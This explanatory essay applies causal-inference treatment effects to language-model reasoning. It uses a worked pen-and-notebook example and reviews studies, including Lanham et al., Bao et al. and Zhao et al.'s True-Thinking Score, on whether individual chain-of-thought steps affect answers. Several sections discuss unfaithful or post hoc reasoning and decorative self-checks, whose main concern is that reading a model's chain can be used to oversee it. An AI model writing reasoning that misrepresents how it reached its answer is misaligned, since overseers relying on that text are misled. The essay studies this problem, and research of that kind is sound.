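# Average treatment effects in language model reasoning: testing steps for necessity and sufficiency

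## Background: treatment effects and written reasoning

An average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in an outcome between applying a treatment and withholding it. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences use it to estimate how a drug or training programme affects a group of people. Recent work applies the same idea to language models, which often write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer a question. The treatment is a piece of that reasoning, and the outcome is the answer.

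### One altered step

Take a small word problem. Pens cost 3 dollars each and a notebook costs 5 dollars. Maya buys four pens and one notebook and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? A model might write:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The notebook adds 5 dollars.
3. The total is 12 + 5 = 17 dollars.
4. The change is 20 − 17 = 3 dollars.

It then answers "3". The four lines are a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, and each line is a step. To test whether step 3 affects the answer, an experimenter changes its total from 17 to 19, removes step 4 and asks for the answer immediately. The model should now answer 1 if it works from the total in step 3, but it should still answer 3 if it works from steps 1 and 2 or had already arrived at 3 before writing anything. The steps before the one being tested, here steps 1 and 2,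 are its context.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use much the same procedure. They cut the chain after the step they are testing, add the words "The final result is", and look at what the model would write next, which is the forced answer. They edit a step by adding small random amounts to its numbers, so the sentence stays grammatical and only the quantities change. They compare the forced answer with the reference answer, y*, which the model reaches after its full, unedited chain. The reference answer may be wrong. The test measures whether a step moves the model towards the answer it actually gave, so a step that leads the model into a mistake counts as much as one that leads it to the correct answer.

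An experimenter can measure the effect of a step even when altering it doesn't change the answer. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The experimenter can therefore read off the probability of "3" after "The final result is". Suppose it is 0.92 with the original step 3 and 0.30 with the altered one (both figures are invented). The effect of the step is the difference, 0.62. If the second probability were 0.91, the effect would be 0.01, and step 3 would have made almost no difference by this test. If it were 0.60, "3" would still be the most likely answer, so a score based only on whether the top answer changed would show no effect.

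Knowing whether written steps affect a model's answer has two practical uses. Long chains of reasoning take time and computing power, so steps that don't affect the answer could be cut. Developers also hope to catch unsafe behaviour by reading what a model writes, which works only if the text is related to how the model reached its decision.

Other research uses the same vocabulary for a different purpose. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) train models to calculate ATEs and related quantities from probabilities stated in a question. They study how well a model does causal statistics, whereas Zhao and colleagues run causal experiments on the model's own reasoning.

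### Potential outcomes and the average effect

The statistical framework comes from work on medical and educational studies. Its usual starting point is *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974), and many later writers cite the compact version in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986). The treatment acts on units, such as patients, plots of land, or classrooms. Each unit u has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) under the treatment t and Y_c(u) under the alternative c, usually called the control. The individual effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

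Holland insists that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Aspirin has one effect on a headache compared with taking nothing and perhaps another compared with taking ibuprofen. The same is true of a line of reasoning. The experiment on Maya's change measures the effect of writing 17 relative to writing 19. Comparing 17 with deleting the line could give a different number.

*Causality*, the opening chapter of Imbens and Rubin's (2015) textbook on causal inference, uses four imaginary patients to show how individual and average effects relate. The outcome is years of survival after treatment with a drug or surgery.

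| Patient | Years if given the drug | Years if given surgery | Individual effect of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | +6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The ATE of surgery is two years, the mean of the last column. It also equals the average of Y_t minus the average of Y_c, 6 − 4. In symbols, E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), where E is the mean over all units.

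Nobody could fill in this table for real patients. Once patient 1 has had the surgery, nobody can observe what would have happened to patient 1 on the drug. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. An observer sees at most one of a unit's two potential outcomes and so never sees the individual effect. To get around this statistically, researchers use the second form of the equation. The two column averages don't have to come from the same people, so researchers can give surgery to some patients and the drug to others, and compare the group means.

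That works only if the groups are alike in their potential outcomes, and Imbens and Rubin's table shows how badly the comparison can mislead when they aren't. Suppose the doctor knows what each patient would do under each treatment and gives everyone the better one. Patients 1 and 3 have surgery and live 7 and 5 years, a mean of 6. Patients 2 and 4 get the drug and live 6 and 8 years, a mean of 7. An onlooker who compares the two groups concludes that the drug is better by a year, when surgery is better by two years on average. The doctor's choice of treatment depended on the outcomes under study, which is a form of confounding. Assigning treatments at random removes it, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on how long anyone will live.

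Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, builds the distinction into the notation. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the frequency of an outcome among units that happen to have X=x. The expression P(Y=y | do(X=x)) is the frequency that would result if someone enforced X=x on the whole population. Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, each giving the variable's value in terms of its causes. The operation do(X=x) deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place, and leaves all the other equations as they were. In the hospital example the deleted equation is the doctor's judgement about who gets surgery. For an outcome that either happens (Y=1) or doesn't, the ATE is then

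P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)).

Pearl notes that P(Y=y | do(X=x)) means the same as the probability that the potential outcome under x equals y.

An accurate ATE can be a poor guide to the effect on a particular unit. In the table, surgery adds two years of life on average but shortens the lives of half the patients. Holland writes that when effects vary a lot from unit to unit, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest, however carefully researchers estimate it. He suggests a partial check, which is to estimate the effect separately in subgroups of the population. If the estimates differ, the effect isn't constant. A treatment can also affect individuals when its average effect is zero. The lecture slides *Causal inference* (2014), which follow a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, use an imaginary family of twenty in which ten members would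 have the outcome if everyone got the treatment and ten would have it if nobody did. The average effect is zero, but the treatment may have helped several members and harmed just as many.

### Running a model under both treatments

Unlike the doctor, an experimenter with a language model can observe both outcomes for the same case. The experimenter gives the model the same question and first two steps twice, once followed by the original step 3 and once by the altered one, and records each outcome. This fills both columns of the table, so the experimenter doesn't need a substitute for missing outcomes.

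This still requires two assumptions, which Holland sets out for cases like flicking a light switch on and off. Temporal stability means that the response to a treatment doesn't depend on when it happens, which isn't true in a room where the light has been flickering all evening. Causal transience means that the first trial doesn't affect the next one, as it would if a person retaking a test remembered the answers. A model whose parameters stay fixed, and which starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, meets both assumptions about as well as any physical device does. They could fail if a company replaced the model between the two runs, or if the system kept notes from one conversation to the next. Running the first prompt again at the end is a simple way to check both.

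Statisticians disagree about how to describe such repeated trials. Imbens and Rubin treat the same object at two times as two different units and call the opposing view "a fundamental mistake", though they allow that for inanimate things such as a tap, it is often reasonable to assume that time makes little difference. In the discussion under a blog post, *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez SUTVA is mostly not necessary* (2026), a statistician rejects this remark, arguing that carrying over a result takes assumptions whether it is from one time to another or from one person to another. This disagreement matters little for a language model, because the comparison needs the same assumption of stability whether two runs count as one unit or two, and that assumption is unusually safe here.

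The experimenter also sets the treatment, which removes the kind of confounding in the doctor example. If a researcher instead collected chains and sorted them by whether they contain a line like "let me check that", the ones with a check might end in wrong answers more often. The check may still be harmless, because models may write it more often on hard problems, just as the doctor sent certain patients to surgery. Inserting or altering the check by hand, on the same problems, removes the link between difficulty and treatment. In Pearl's terms, each step is normally a function of the question, the earlier steps and some randomness in how the model picks its words. The edit replaces that function with fixed text and leaves the process that turns text into an answer unchanged.

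The word "average" needs some care in this setting. For a step s, its altered version s' and the context C, the basic comparison is

P(y*|C,s) − P(y*|C,s').

Zhao and colleagues call this an ATE. They compute it a second time with the numbers in the context also changed, and combine the two results into a True-Thinking Score. But each comparison concerns one step in one chain, written by one model for one question. The only averaging is over the answers the model might give to a single prompt. A probability of 0.92 means that if the model sampled its forced answer from its own probabilities a hundred times, about 92 of the samples would be "3". In Holland's terms, this is closer to an individual effect than to an average one. A mean over all the steps of a chain, or over a whole set of problems, is a further average, with the same weaknesses as the bottom row of the patients' table. It can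 be small because every step matters a little, or because two steps matter a lot and fifty don't matter. If the effects keep their signs, it can also be small because those that raise the probability of y* cancel those that lower it.

### What the experimenter still has to assume

When experimenters set the treatment themselves, they satisfy the assumption that the treated and untreated cases are alike, which epidemiologists call exchangeability. Causal claims also require other assumptions that have little to do with who chose the treatment.

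Consistency requires a single, well-defined treatment. Imbens and Rubin imagine two tablets, both labelled aspirin, one of which is old and has lost some of its strength. "The outcome if you take an aspirin" then has no single value, since it depends on which tablet you get. Random assignment does not remove this ambiguity. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* argues that a randomised trial secures consistency by design, because the investigators define and control the treatment, which is fair when all the tablets are the same. When they differ, Imbens and Rubin suggest either counting the weak and strong tablets as separate treatments or defining the treatment as a tablet drawn at random from the packet, in which case the effect is an average over the two strengths. An "altered step 3" is also ambiguous, because the new total could be 18, 19 or 170,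 and a model may respond differently to each.

The next assumption, no interference, is that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on the treatment other units receive. Vaccination is the standard counterexample. Your own dose may save your life if nobody else has had the vaccine, but it changes nothing if everyone around you has had a perfect one, because nobody can infect you. So the effect of the vaccine on you is undefined until we specify what your neighbours received. One remedy is to take the whole community as the unit. Rubin called this assumption, together with the single-version requirement, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

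Separate runs of a model don't interfere with one another so long as they share no memory. Steps within a single chain are more like the neighbours, because the effect of one step can depend on the others. In the pen problem, steps 1 and 2 already contain everything needed to work out the total, so a model that reads them may not need step 3. If steps 1 and 2 had the wrong numbers, step 3 could decide the answer. An estimate of a step's effect therefore means little unless it is reported with the step's context.

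Finally, positivity requires that every kind of unit could receive each treatment. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Current guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for them, so a hospital registry will contain no such patients who were treated, and adding more patients under the same guidelines won't help. The primer distinguishes this from a chance gap, where patients of some type could have been treated but none in the data were. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) makes the stronger claim that when a treatment is impossible for some people, its effect on them is undefined.

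Positivity literally holds for every step, because an experimenter can insert any sentence into any chain. But a competent model would almost never write 12 + 5 = 19 on its own.

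## The view that altering a step in its original context is enough

On the simplest view of how to measure a step's effect, the experimenter should change only that step and leave the earlier ones alone. In Maya's problem, changing 17 to 19 puts one unlikely sentence into a chain that the model otherwise generated. The difference P(y*|C,s) − P(y*|C,s') is then the intact-context effect, or ATE(1).

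Zhao and colleagues call this a test of necessity and use it as one half of their score. The argument for using it alone is that we want to explain the answer the model actually gave. When the model answered that Maya would get 3 dollars, its context contained steps 1 and 2 with their original numbers. To find out whether step 3 made a difference to that answer, we should keep those steps and change only step 3. The model never read that four pens cost 14 dollars, so how it would have answered then is a separate question. Similarly, a doctor who wonders whether a drug helped a patient compares the patient with and without the drug, and doesn't add a second illness to the comparison.

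The single comparison also involves fewer arbitrary choices. To corrupt the context, an experimenter must choose which earlier numbers to change and by how much, and each choice creates another version of the treatment. The single comparison is also easier to interpret, because a negative ATE(1) means the step pushed the model away from its answer. The True-Thinking Score averages two absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect or the context in which it appeared.

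### Cutting the chain and inserting mistakes

Early experiments altered chains in their original context without calling the results treatment effects. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model's reasoning was post hoc, meaning written after the conclusion was settled. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains per question. The chains were short by current standards, averaging four sentences.

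In their "early answering" test, they cut each chain after every sentence, starting with no reasoning, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did after the full chain. In their "adding mistakes" test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. With 20% in place of 24% in the inserted sentence, the model calculated 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

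The table gives their summary measure, the area over the curve. It is zero if the answer stays the same wherever the cut or mistake comes, and it rises as the answer changes more often.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.77 |
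| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

A chain can evidently affect answers without improving them. LogiQA has the second-highest scores in both tests, but reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one point. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the larger model could often answer confidently without the chain. They also caution that they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning, so they couldn't check whether the tests were measuring it correctly.

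These tests hold different things fixed. Early answering keeps the steps before the cut and removes everything after it, so a single cut measures the joint effect of all the missing steps. Comparing two neighbouring cuts isolates one step, but it compares that step with no step, whereas the pen experiment compares 17 with 19. Adding mistakes keeps the earlier steps, changes one, and lets everything after it vary. If the model corrects the error in the next sentence, the answer stays the same and the step counts as having no effect.

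Another comparison drops one step and keeps all the others, including the later ones. This holds the most text fixed, but it can be uninformative. If we delete step 3 from Maya's chain, step 4 still reads 20 − 17 = 3, and the model can copy the answer from there. Lanham and colleagues avoided the same problem in a paraphrasing test. Their chains almost always stated the answer near the end, so they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest. Deletion also leaves step 4 using a total that no earlier line has worked out.

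The procedure of Zhao and colleagues deals with several of these problems, because it alters a step instead of deleting it and leaves no later text that could reveal the answer. Anthropic used a different sort of test, giving a model a hint about the answer and checking whether its reasoning mentioned using it. This can reveal an influence missing from the chain, but it doesn't measure the effect of any step in the chain.

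Researchers now use the 2023 tests mainly to compare whole sets of chains. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used early answering and adding mistakes to compare prompting methods, and found that answers changed most often with a method that breaks the question into subquestions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares languages using the same two tests, paraphrasing, and a fourth test from Lanham and colleagues that replaces the chain with rows of dots.

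### The effect of a whole chain over many questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, bring in the formal vocabulary of ATEs. They divide a model's work into an instruction Z, a chain of thought X and an answer Y, and estimate two effects:

- the effect of the chain with the instruction fixed, E(Y|Z, do(X)) − E(Y|Z)
- the effect of the instruction with the chain fixed, E(Y|X, do(Z)) − E(Y|X)

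Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so each effect is a change in accuracy. The baseline is the model's performance with its own chain and the standard instruction.

They intervene on the chain by replacing the model's reasoning with a correct solution (the "golden" chain) or by corrupting it (the "random" chain), changing digits in mathematical problems or negating the last third of the statements in logical ones. They intervene on the instruction by having GPT-4 reword it for an arbitrary role, such as a chef or a detective, or by adding a misleading hint, "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The question stays the same throughout. They test each change to the instruction with the model's own chain and, where they have one, with the golden chain.

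The tasks are addition and multiplication of whole numbers, school-level word problems (GSM8K), and three sets of logic questions (ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA). Each has between 500 and 600 questions, apart from FOLIO, which has 204. The main models are GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. An effect is treated as real if McNemar's test gives p < 0.01. The test uses only the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and checks whether the imbalance between the two groups is larger than chance would explain.

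They then sort each model-task pair into one of four causal structures. In type I (causal chain), which they consider ideal, only the reasoning affects the answer. In type II (common cause), only the instruction affects it, and the reasoning is more like an explanation of an answer the model was already likely to give. In type III (full connection), both affect the answer, and in type IV (isolation), neither does.

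The results for GPT-4 are below. A dagger marks a significant effect, and a dash means Bao and colleagues had no golden chain for the task.

| Task | Accuracy, own chain | Golden chain | Random chain | Misleading hint, own chain | Misleading hint, golden chain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.006 | −0.174† | −0.154† | II |
| Multiplication | 0.858 | +0.062† | −0.818† | −0.010 | −0.026 | I |
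| GSM8K | 0.948 | +0.052† | −0.016 | −0.002 | −0.006 | I |
| ProofWriter | 0.708 | +0.285† | −0.082† | −0.005 | −0.060† | III |
| FOLIO | 0.686 | – | −0.049 | −0.015 | – | IV |
| LogiQA | 0.685 | – | −0.002 | −0.010 | – | IV |

The chain affected GPT-4's answers on multiplication, GSM8K and ProofWriter, but had no significant effect on addition, FOLIO or LogiQA. Rewording the instruction had no significant effect on any task.

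The addition result is convincing. GPT-4 got 99.6% of six-digit sums right when told to answer directly, so it hardly needed a chain. In about 74% of cases, it also wrote faulty working and still gave the correct sum. The findings for FOLIO and LogiQA are weaker, because each depends on the random chain alone. On FOLIO, GPT-4 gave about ten fewer correct answers out of 204 with that chain. The drop may be a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

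On GSM8K, GPT-4 answered 474 of the 500 questions correctly with its own chain and all 500 with the golden chain, so the only evidence of an effect comes from the remaining 26 questions. They show that GPT-4 will follow a correct solution written by someone else, but not that its own chain produced its answers, which is what the single comparison is supposed to establish. The random chain comes closer to testing that. It cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task by 0.724 but had almost no effect on GPT-4's.

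GPT-4 probably used its reasoning on GSM8K, since its accuracy was 0.932 with a chain full of wrong digits but only 0.496 when it had to answer directly. Presumably it repaired the numbers, or the corrupted chain still showed it which operations to carry out. The effect of the chain in its original context therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with. The effect is large when the alternative is no chain, and very small when the alternative is a chain with wrong digits.

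Across the four models and six tasks, Bao and colleagues count 4 cases of type I, 5 of type II, 10 of type III and 5 of type IV. Larger models weren't consistently closer to the ideal. Adding two worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt increased the average size of the chain's effect from 0.208 to 0.251 and reduced the instruction's from 0.122 to 0.059. In a smaller model, Mistral-7B, further training reduced the chain's average effect from 0.204 in the base model to 0.179 after training on example responses and 0.138 after training on human preferences.

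Some of these numbers depend on how the experimenters altered the chain. Bao and colleagues report that negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of a logical argument made no significant difference, so they negated those at the end. Shuffling the steps or swapping names typically made the model start a new line of reasoning, so they dropped those methods. Their estimates therefore describe the effect of errors chosen because models respond to them, and a random error might have a smaller effect.

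Such an ATE also differs from the effect of step 3 in Maya's problem. Bao and colleagues change a large part of a chain and average over hundreds of questions. Each question counts as −1 if the answer went from right to wrong, 0 if it stayed as it was, and +1 if it went from wrong to right. The effect of step 3 is on the model's own answer to one question, whether or not that answer is right. Neither number can be calculated from the other. A chain can have a large average effect while most of its steps do nothing, and McNemar's test would show no effect for a chain that turns 40 wrong answers right and 40 right answers wrong.

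### Reasoning models

Newer models often produce long exploratory thinking before a tidier written solution. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to these reasoning models by treating the thinking, T, as a fourth variable and estimating its effect while holding the instruction and the written solution fixed.

They also rescale the effects. If a corrupted chain takes one model's accuracy from 0.9 to 0 and another's from 0.7 to 0, the ATEs differ even though both models lost everything they had to lose. So they define a relative effect:

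R-ATE = ATE / largest possible ATE.

DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 99.0% of the multiplication problems right with its own solution and 65.2% with a corrupted one. The ATE is a loss of 33.8 percentage points, and the R-ATE is 33.8/99.0, or 34.1%.

For DeepSeek-R1, corrupting the written solution had a significant effect on all six tasks, with R-ATEs from 8.3% on LogiQA to 72.1% on addition. Corrupting the thinking never had a significant effect, and the largest R-ATE was 1.9%. The thinking may still have influenced the answer through the solution, which the model had written after thinking. The experimenters held that solution fixed, so the test couldn't detect such influence. In QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, the thinking had a significant direct effect on four of the six tasks.

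Fu, Bao and colleagues find the ideal type I structure in 30% of cases for ordinary language models and 63% for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reach it on five of six tasks, while three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output reach it on three. The researchers credit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way, the number of tasks on which it reached type I rose from one to four.

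That increase is less impressive given that the chain's average R-ATE fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The labels improved because the misleading hint stopped having a significant effect on three tasks. The training therefore seems to have made the model harder to distract, with no sign that it relied more on its reasoning.

The four labels are fragile. The 2025 paper uses only harmful interventions and drops the golden chain, which moves GPT-4 on GSM8K from type I to type IV. Seven of the 24 model-task pairs that appear in both papers have different labels. A label can also depend on a few questions. DeepSeek-R1 misses the ideal on addition because a misleading hint reduced its correct answers by nine out of 500. The effect sizes are more informative than the types, and they support a narrower conclusion, which is that damaging the written solution lowers accuracy in most of these models,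 by an amount that varies greatly from task to task.

### Scoring the effect of one step on the next

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, propose a measure for individual steps, which they call the CoT Average Causal Effect. For a step c_i, they take the earlier steps it depends on, pa_i, and define one effect on the answer and one on the step itself. Leaving out the question and instruction, which stay fixed, these are:

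γ_a = E[(a_i | do(pa_i)) − (a_i | pa_i)]

γ_l = E[(c_i | do(pa_i)) − (c_i | pa_i)]

Here a_i is the answer the model would give after step i. The overall effect is αγ_a + βγ_l, where the weights α and β add up to 1. In Maya's problem, γ_l for step 3 would measure how much "12 + 5 = 17" depends on steps 1 and 2. This is useful to know because it would reveal links within a chain that a test on the final answer can miss.

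But the paper estimates these differences by giving a language model the question and the steps and asking it to rate the impact out of 100, rather than by changing steps and running the model again. This rating could be wrong in the same way as a person's guess about why they chose something. The paper also interprets the score inconsistently. Its formal definition counts a causal relation as present when the score is below a threshold, but its algorithm treats a score below the threshold as a fault and rewrites the step.

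To test this rewriting, Fu, Ding and colleagues start from 3,400 worked solutions to mathematical problems, about half of which contain errors, and have a model rewrite low-scoring steps until they pass. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems is 0.634 after rewriting, compared with 0.197 when the model writes its own chain. Much of this gain comes from the supplied solutions, which give 0.499 on their own. The remaining improvement suggests that the procedure helps correct mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the scores match the effects in the formulas.

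### A step that repeats earlier text

The main objection to the single comparison is that it can miss a step's effect when the model can get the same information from other steps. Suppose that changing 17 to 19 lowers the probability of "3" by only 0.01. The model may not have used step 3, or it may have used the total from step 3 in the original run and gone back to steps 1 and 2 only when 19 didn't fit. Similarly, a building with a backup generator keeps its lights on when someone cuts the mains, even if the mains was powering them before.

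Defenders of the single comparison can accept all of this. The lights didn't need the mains, and Maya's answer didn't need step 3. With steps 1 and 2 in place, the model would have answered 3 anyway, so step 3 doesn't explain why it gave that answer rather than another. Someone shortening the chain could safely cut step 3, and someone reading the chain to check on the model would lose little without it, because steps 1 and 2 contain the same information. ATE(1) measures whether a step was needed, so a value near zero is correct for a step that wasn't.

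This reply works well for one step at a time, but steps that have no effect when altered individually may have one when altered together. If a chain states the total twice and the experimenter keeps all the other text, deleting either statement may change nothing while deleting both changes the answer. Cutting the chain after the tested step helps, because the first statement then has no later copy to back it up. But if the model has to answer straight after step 1, most of the calculation is still to come, and the probability of "3" might be 0.40 with the correct cost of the pens and 0.35 with a wrong one (again, invented figures). Step 1 then appears weak because the test comes too early, and step 3 appears weak because steps 1 and 2 back it up, even though altering all three might change the answer.

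The natural response is to treat the three steps as one treatment and alter them together. Everything outside the group stays as the model wrote it, so this is still a single comparison in the original context. But a chain of 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs and far more groups of three or four, and we can't tell from a group's effect how much each step contributed. Corrupting the earlier steps can expose a duplicated step with fewer comparisons, provided that the model's behaviour in the corrupted context is relevant to the answer it originally gave.

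## The view that a step must be tested in both an intact and a corrupted context

Zhao and colleagues measure a step's effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed. The second test is needed because intact earlier steps can be enough to produce the answer, which hides what the step can do. Similarly, an engineer can't test a backup generator by checking whether the lights are on until she cuts the mains supply.

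### "And" steps and "or" steps

In a summary of their work posted on the online forum LessWrong, Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute to an answer. An "and" step works together with the earlier steps, and the model needs all of them. For example, if a model counts the even numbers in each of three lists and then adds up the counts, an error in any one count makes the total wrong. An "or" step gives the model another route to an answer that the earlier steps already support. Their examples are a verification step and an alternative solution.

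A clear case in Maya's problem would be a fifth line after the original four:

5. Wait, let me check: 20 − 12 = 8, and 8 − 5 = 3.

Changing the numbers in this line would barely affect the answer, because step 4 already gives the change as 3. To an experimenter who measured only the intact-context effect, the check would look decorative. Zhao and colleagues argue that studies relying on this comparison can label an "or" step unfaithful even though it contributed to the answer.

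The single comparison is meant to explain why the model gave one answer and not another. Zhao and colleagues instead ask whether the chain accurately records the model's computation. They call a chain unfaithful when the model writes that it relies on certain steps but does not use them internally. The model can use a step that isn't necessary, just as someone who adds up a bill by hand and then checks it on a calculator has used the calculator even if the first total was right.

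The case for a second context is strongest for steps like line 5, which check earlier work. A check matters when an earlier step is wrong, so an experimenter who leaves those steps correct can't find out whether the model would act on the check when it matters. People who rely on a model to catch its own mistakes need to know this. Measuring a step in both contexts also shows how much its effect depends on the steps around it. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues describe this as separating "needed with support" from "helpful on its own".

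### The four measurements

To score the steps of a chain, Zhao and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They let the model write a full chain, always taking the most probable next token so that a rerun gives the same text. They then force an answer at the end of the chain and record it as the reference answer, y*.
2. They split the chain into sentences and treat each sentence as a step.
3. They alter the step under test by adding a small offset, drawn at random from −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, to its numbers. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it.
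4. They corrupt the context by changing its numbers. Sentences without numbers stay as they are.
5. They remove everything after the tested step, add the cue "The final result is", and record the probability of y*. They do this for all four combinations of original or corrupted context and original or altered step.

Because the offsets are small, any change in the probability of y* should come from how the model treats the content of the step.

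Here are four invented probabilities of "3" for line 5 of Maya's chain. In the corrupted context, step 4 might read 22 − 16 = 5, and the altered check might read 21 − 10 = 9 and 7 − 6 = 1.

| | Original step, s | Altered step, s' |
|---|---|---|
| Original context, C | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Corrupted context, C' | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Each row gives one effect:

ATE(1) = P(y*|C,s) − P(y*|C,s') = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05

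ATE(0) = P(y*|C',s) − P(y*|C',s') = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

The True-Thinking Score is the mean of their absolute values:

TTS = (|ATE(1)| + |ATE(0)|) / 2 = (0.05 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.325

The check has little effect on the answer in the original context. In the corrupted context, the model answers 3 with a probability of 0.70 if the check is right and 0.10 if it's wrong, so it evidently can use the check. Averaging the effects in the two contexts gives a score of 0.325, the same as for a step with an effect of 0.325 in both. A step that matters in only one context can't score above 0.5.

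The design is cheap compared with altering groups of steps together, since a chain of 50 steps takes only 200 measurements.

The second context adds nothing for the first step in a chain, which has no earlier steps to corrupt, so its two effects are the same measurement. The same is true of any step preceded only by sentences without numbers. Both contexts also keep the original question, so in Maya's problem the model can still read that pens cost 3 dollars each and that she pays with a 20-dollar note. A model that is good at mental arithmetic could answer 3 from the question alone, and every step would then score close to zero in both contexts.

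Deleting steps that contain no numbers also means that scores in the same chain measure different things. The score for "12 + 5 = 17" measures the effect of having the right number instead of a wrong one, while the score for "Let me try another approach" measures the effect of including the sentence at all.

### Why the score ignores direction

Suppose a model writes that Maya's total is 18 dollars, then corrects this to 17 two lines later. If the experimenter cuts the chain just after the mistake, the probability of "3" might be 0.20 with the original line and 0.35 with an altered one, so ATE(1) is −0.15. The model is clearly using the faulty line. Zhao and colleagues take absolute values to measure how much the model relies on a step, whether the step helps or misleads it.

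This also prevents the two effects from cancelling out. A step that raises the probability of y* by 0.40 in one context and lowers it by 0.40 in the other would have a signed average of zero, even though it has a large effect in both.

The drawback is that chance differences no longer cancel either. If chance raises the probability by 0.02 for one step and lowers it by 0.02 for the next, the signed effects average to zero but the absolute effects average to 0.02. A mean score over many steps will therefore tend to be a little too high. This gives no reason to doubt the main finding of Zhao and colleagues that most steps score very low, because the bias raises scores.

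### A few steps with large effects

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, tests three fairly small reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Nemotron-1.5B. Its math problems come from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME, and from the widely used MATH collection.

For the Qwen model on AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues report a mean TTS of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. The invented check in Maya's problem, with a score of 0.325, would be among the most influential steps here.

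The effects are concentrated in a few steps. The 2.3% of steps with effects above 0.7 contribute at least 0.016 to the mean of 0.03, and the 4.1% with effects between 0.3 and 0.7 contribute at least another 0.012. Together they account for nearly all of the mean, so the remaining 93.6% of steps contribute almost nothing.

High and low scores occur throughout the chain, although later steps score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is too coarse to label a whole chain faithful or post hoc, as researchers tend to do in experiments on complete chains. The first steps may score lower partly because the model is forced to answer too early.

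Zhao and colleagues also find about the same pattern on AIME as on easier problems. They take this as evidence against other researchers' suggestion that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without it. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a model could depend on its chain as a whole while most individual sentences add nothing. Hard problems tend to produce long chains with many false starts, and a few essential steps among hundreds would give the same pattern.

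The most direct evidence for using two contexts is that the two effects often disagree. Zhao and colleagues sort steps by whether each effect is above or below its mean, and find many with a low ATE(1) and a high ATE(0). Testing only in the original context would have missed these steps. However, if the mean TTS on AIME is 0.03, the means of the two absolute effects add up to only 0.06, so a step with an effect of a few hundredths could count as high. The disagreement shows that the second comparison detects something different, but we would need the full distribution of ATE(0) among steps with a low ATE(1) to know how often the difference is as large as in the invented example. Zhao and colleagues also report that the combined score does better than ATE(1) alone in experiments that manipulate the model's internal state.

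### Checks that change nothing

The "aha moments" in the paper's title are self-verification steps, where a model writes something like "Wait, let me recompute". Models trained to reason at length produce many of them, and readers often take them as a sign that the model is checking its work. Zhao and colleagues find that about 12% of these steps in the Qwen model and 21% in Nemotron have a TTS below 0.005.

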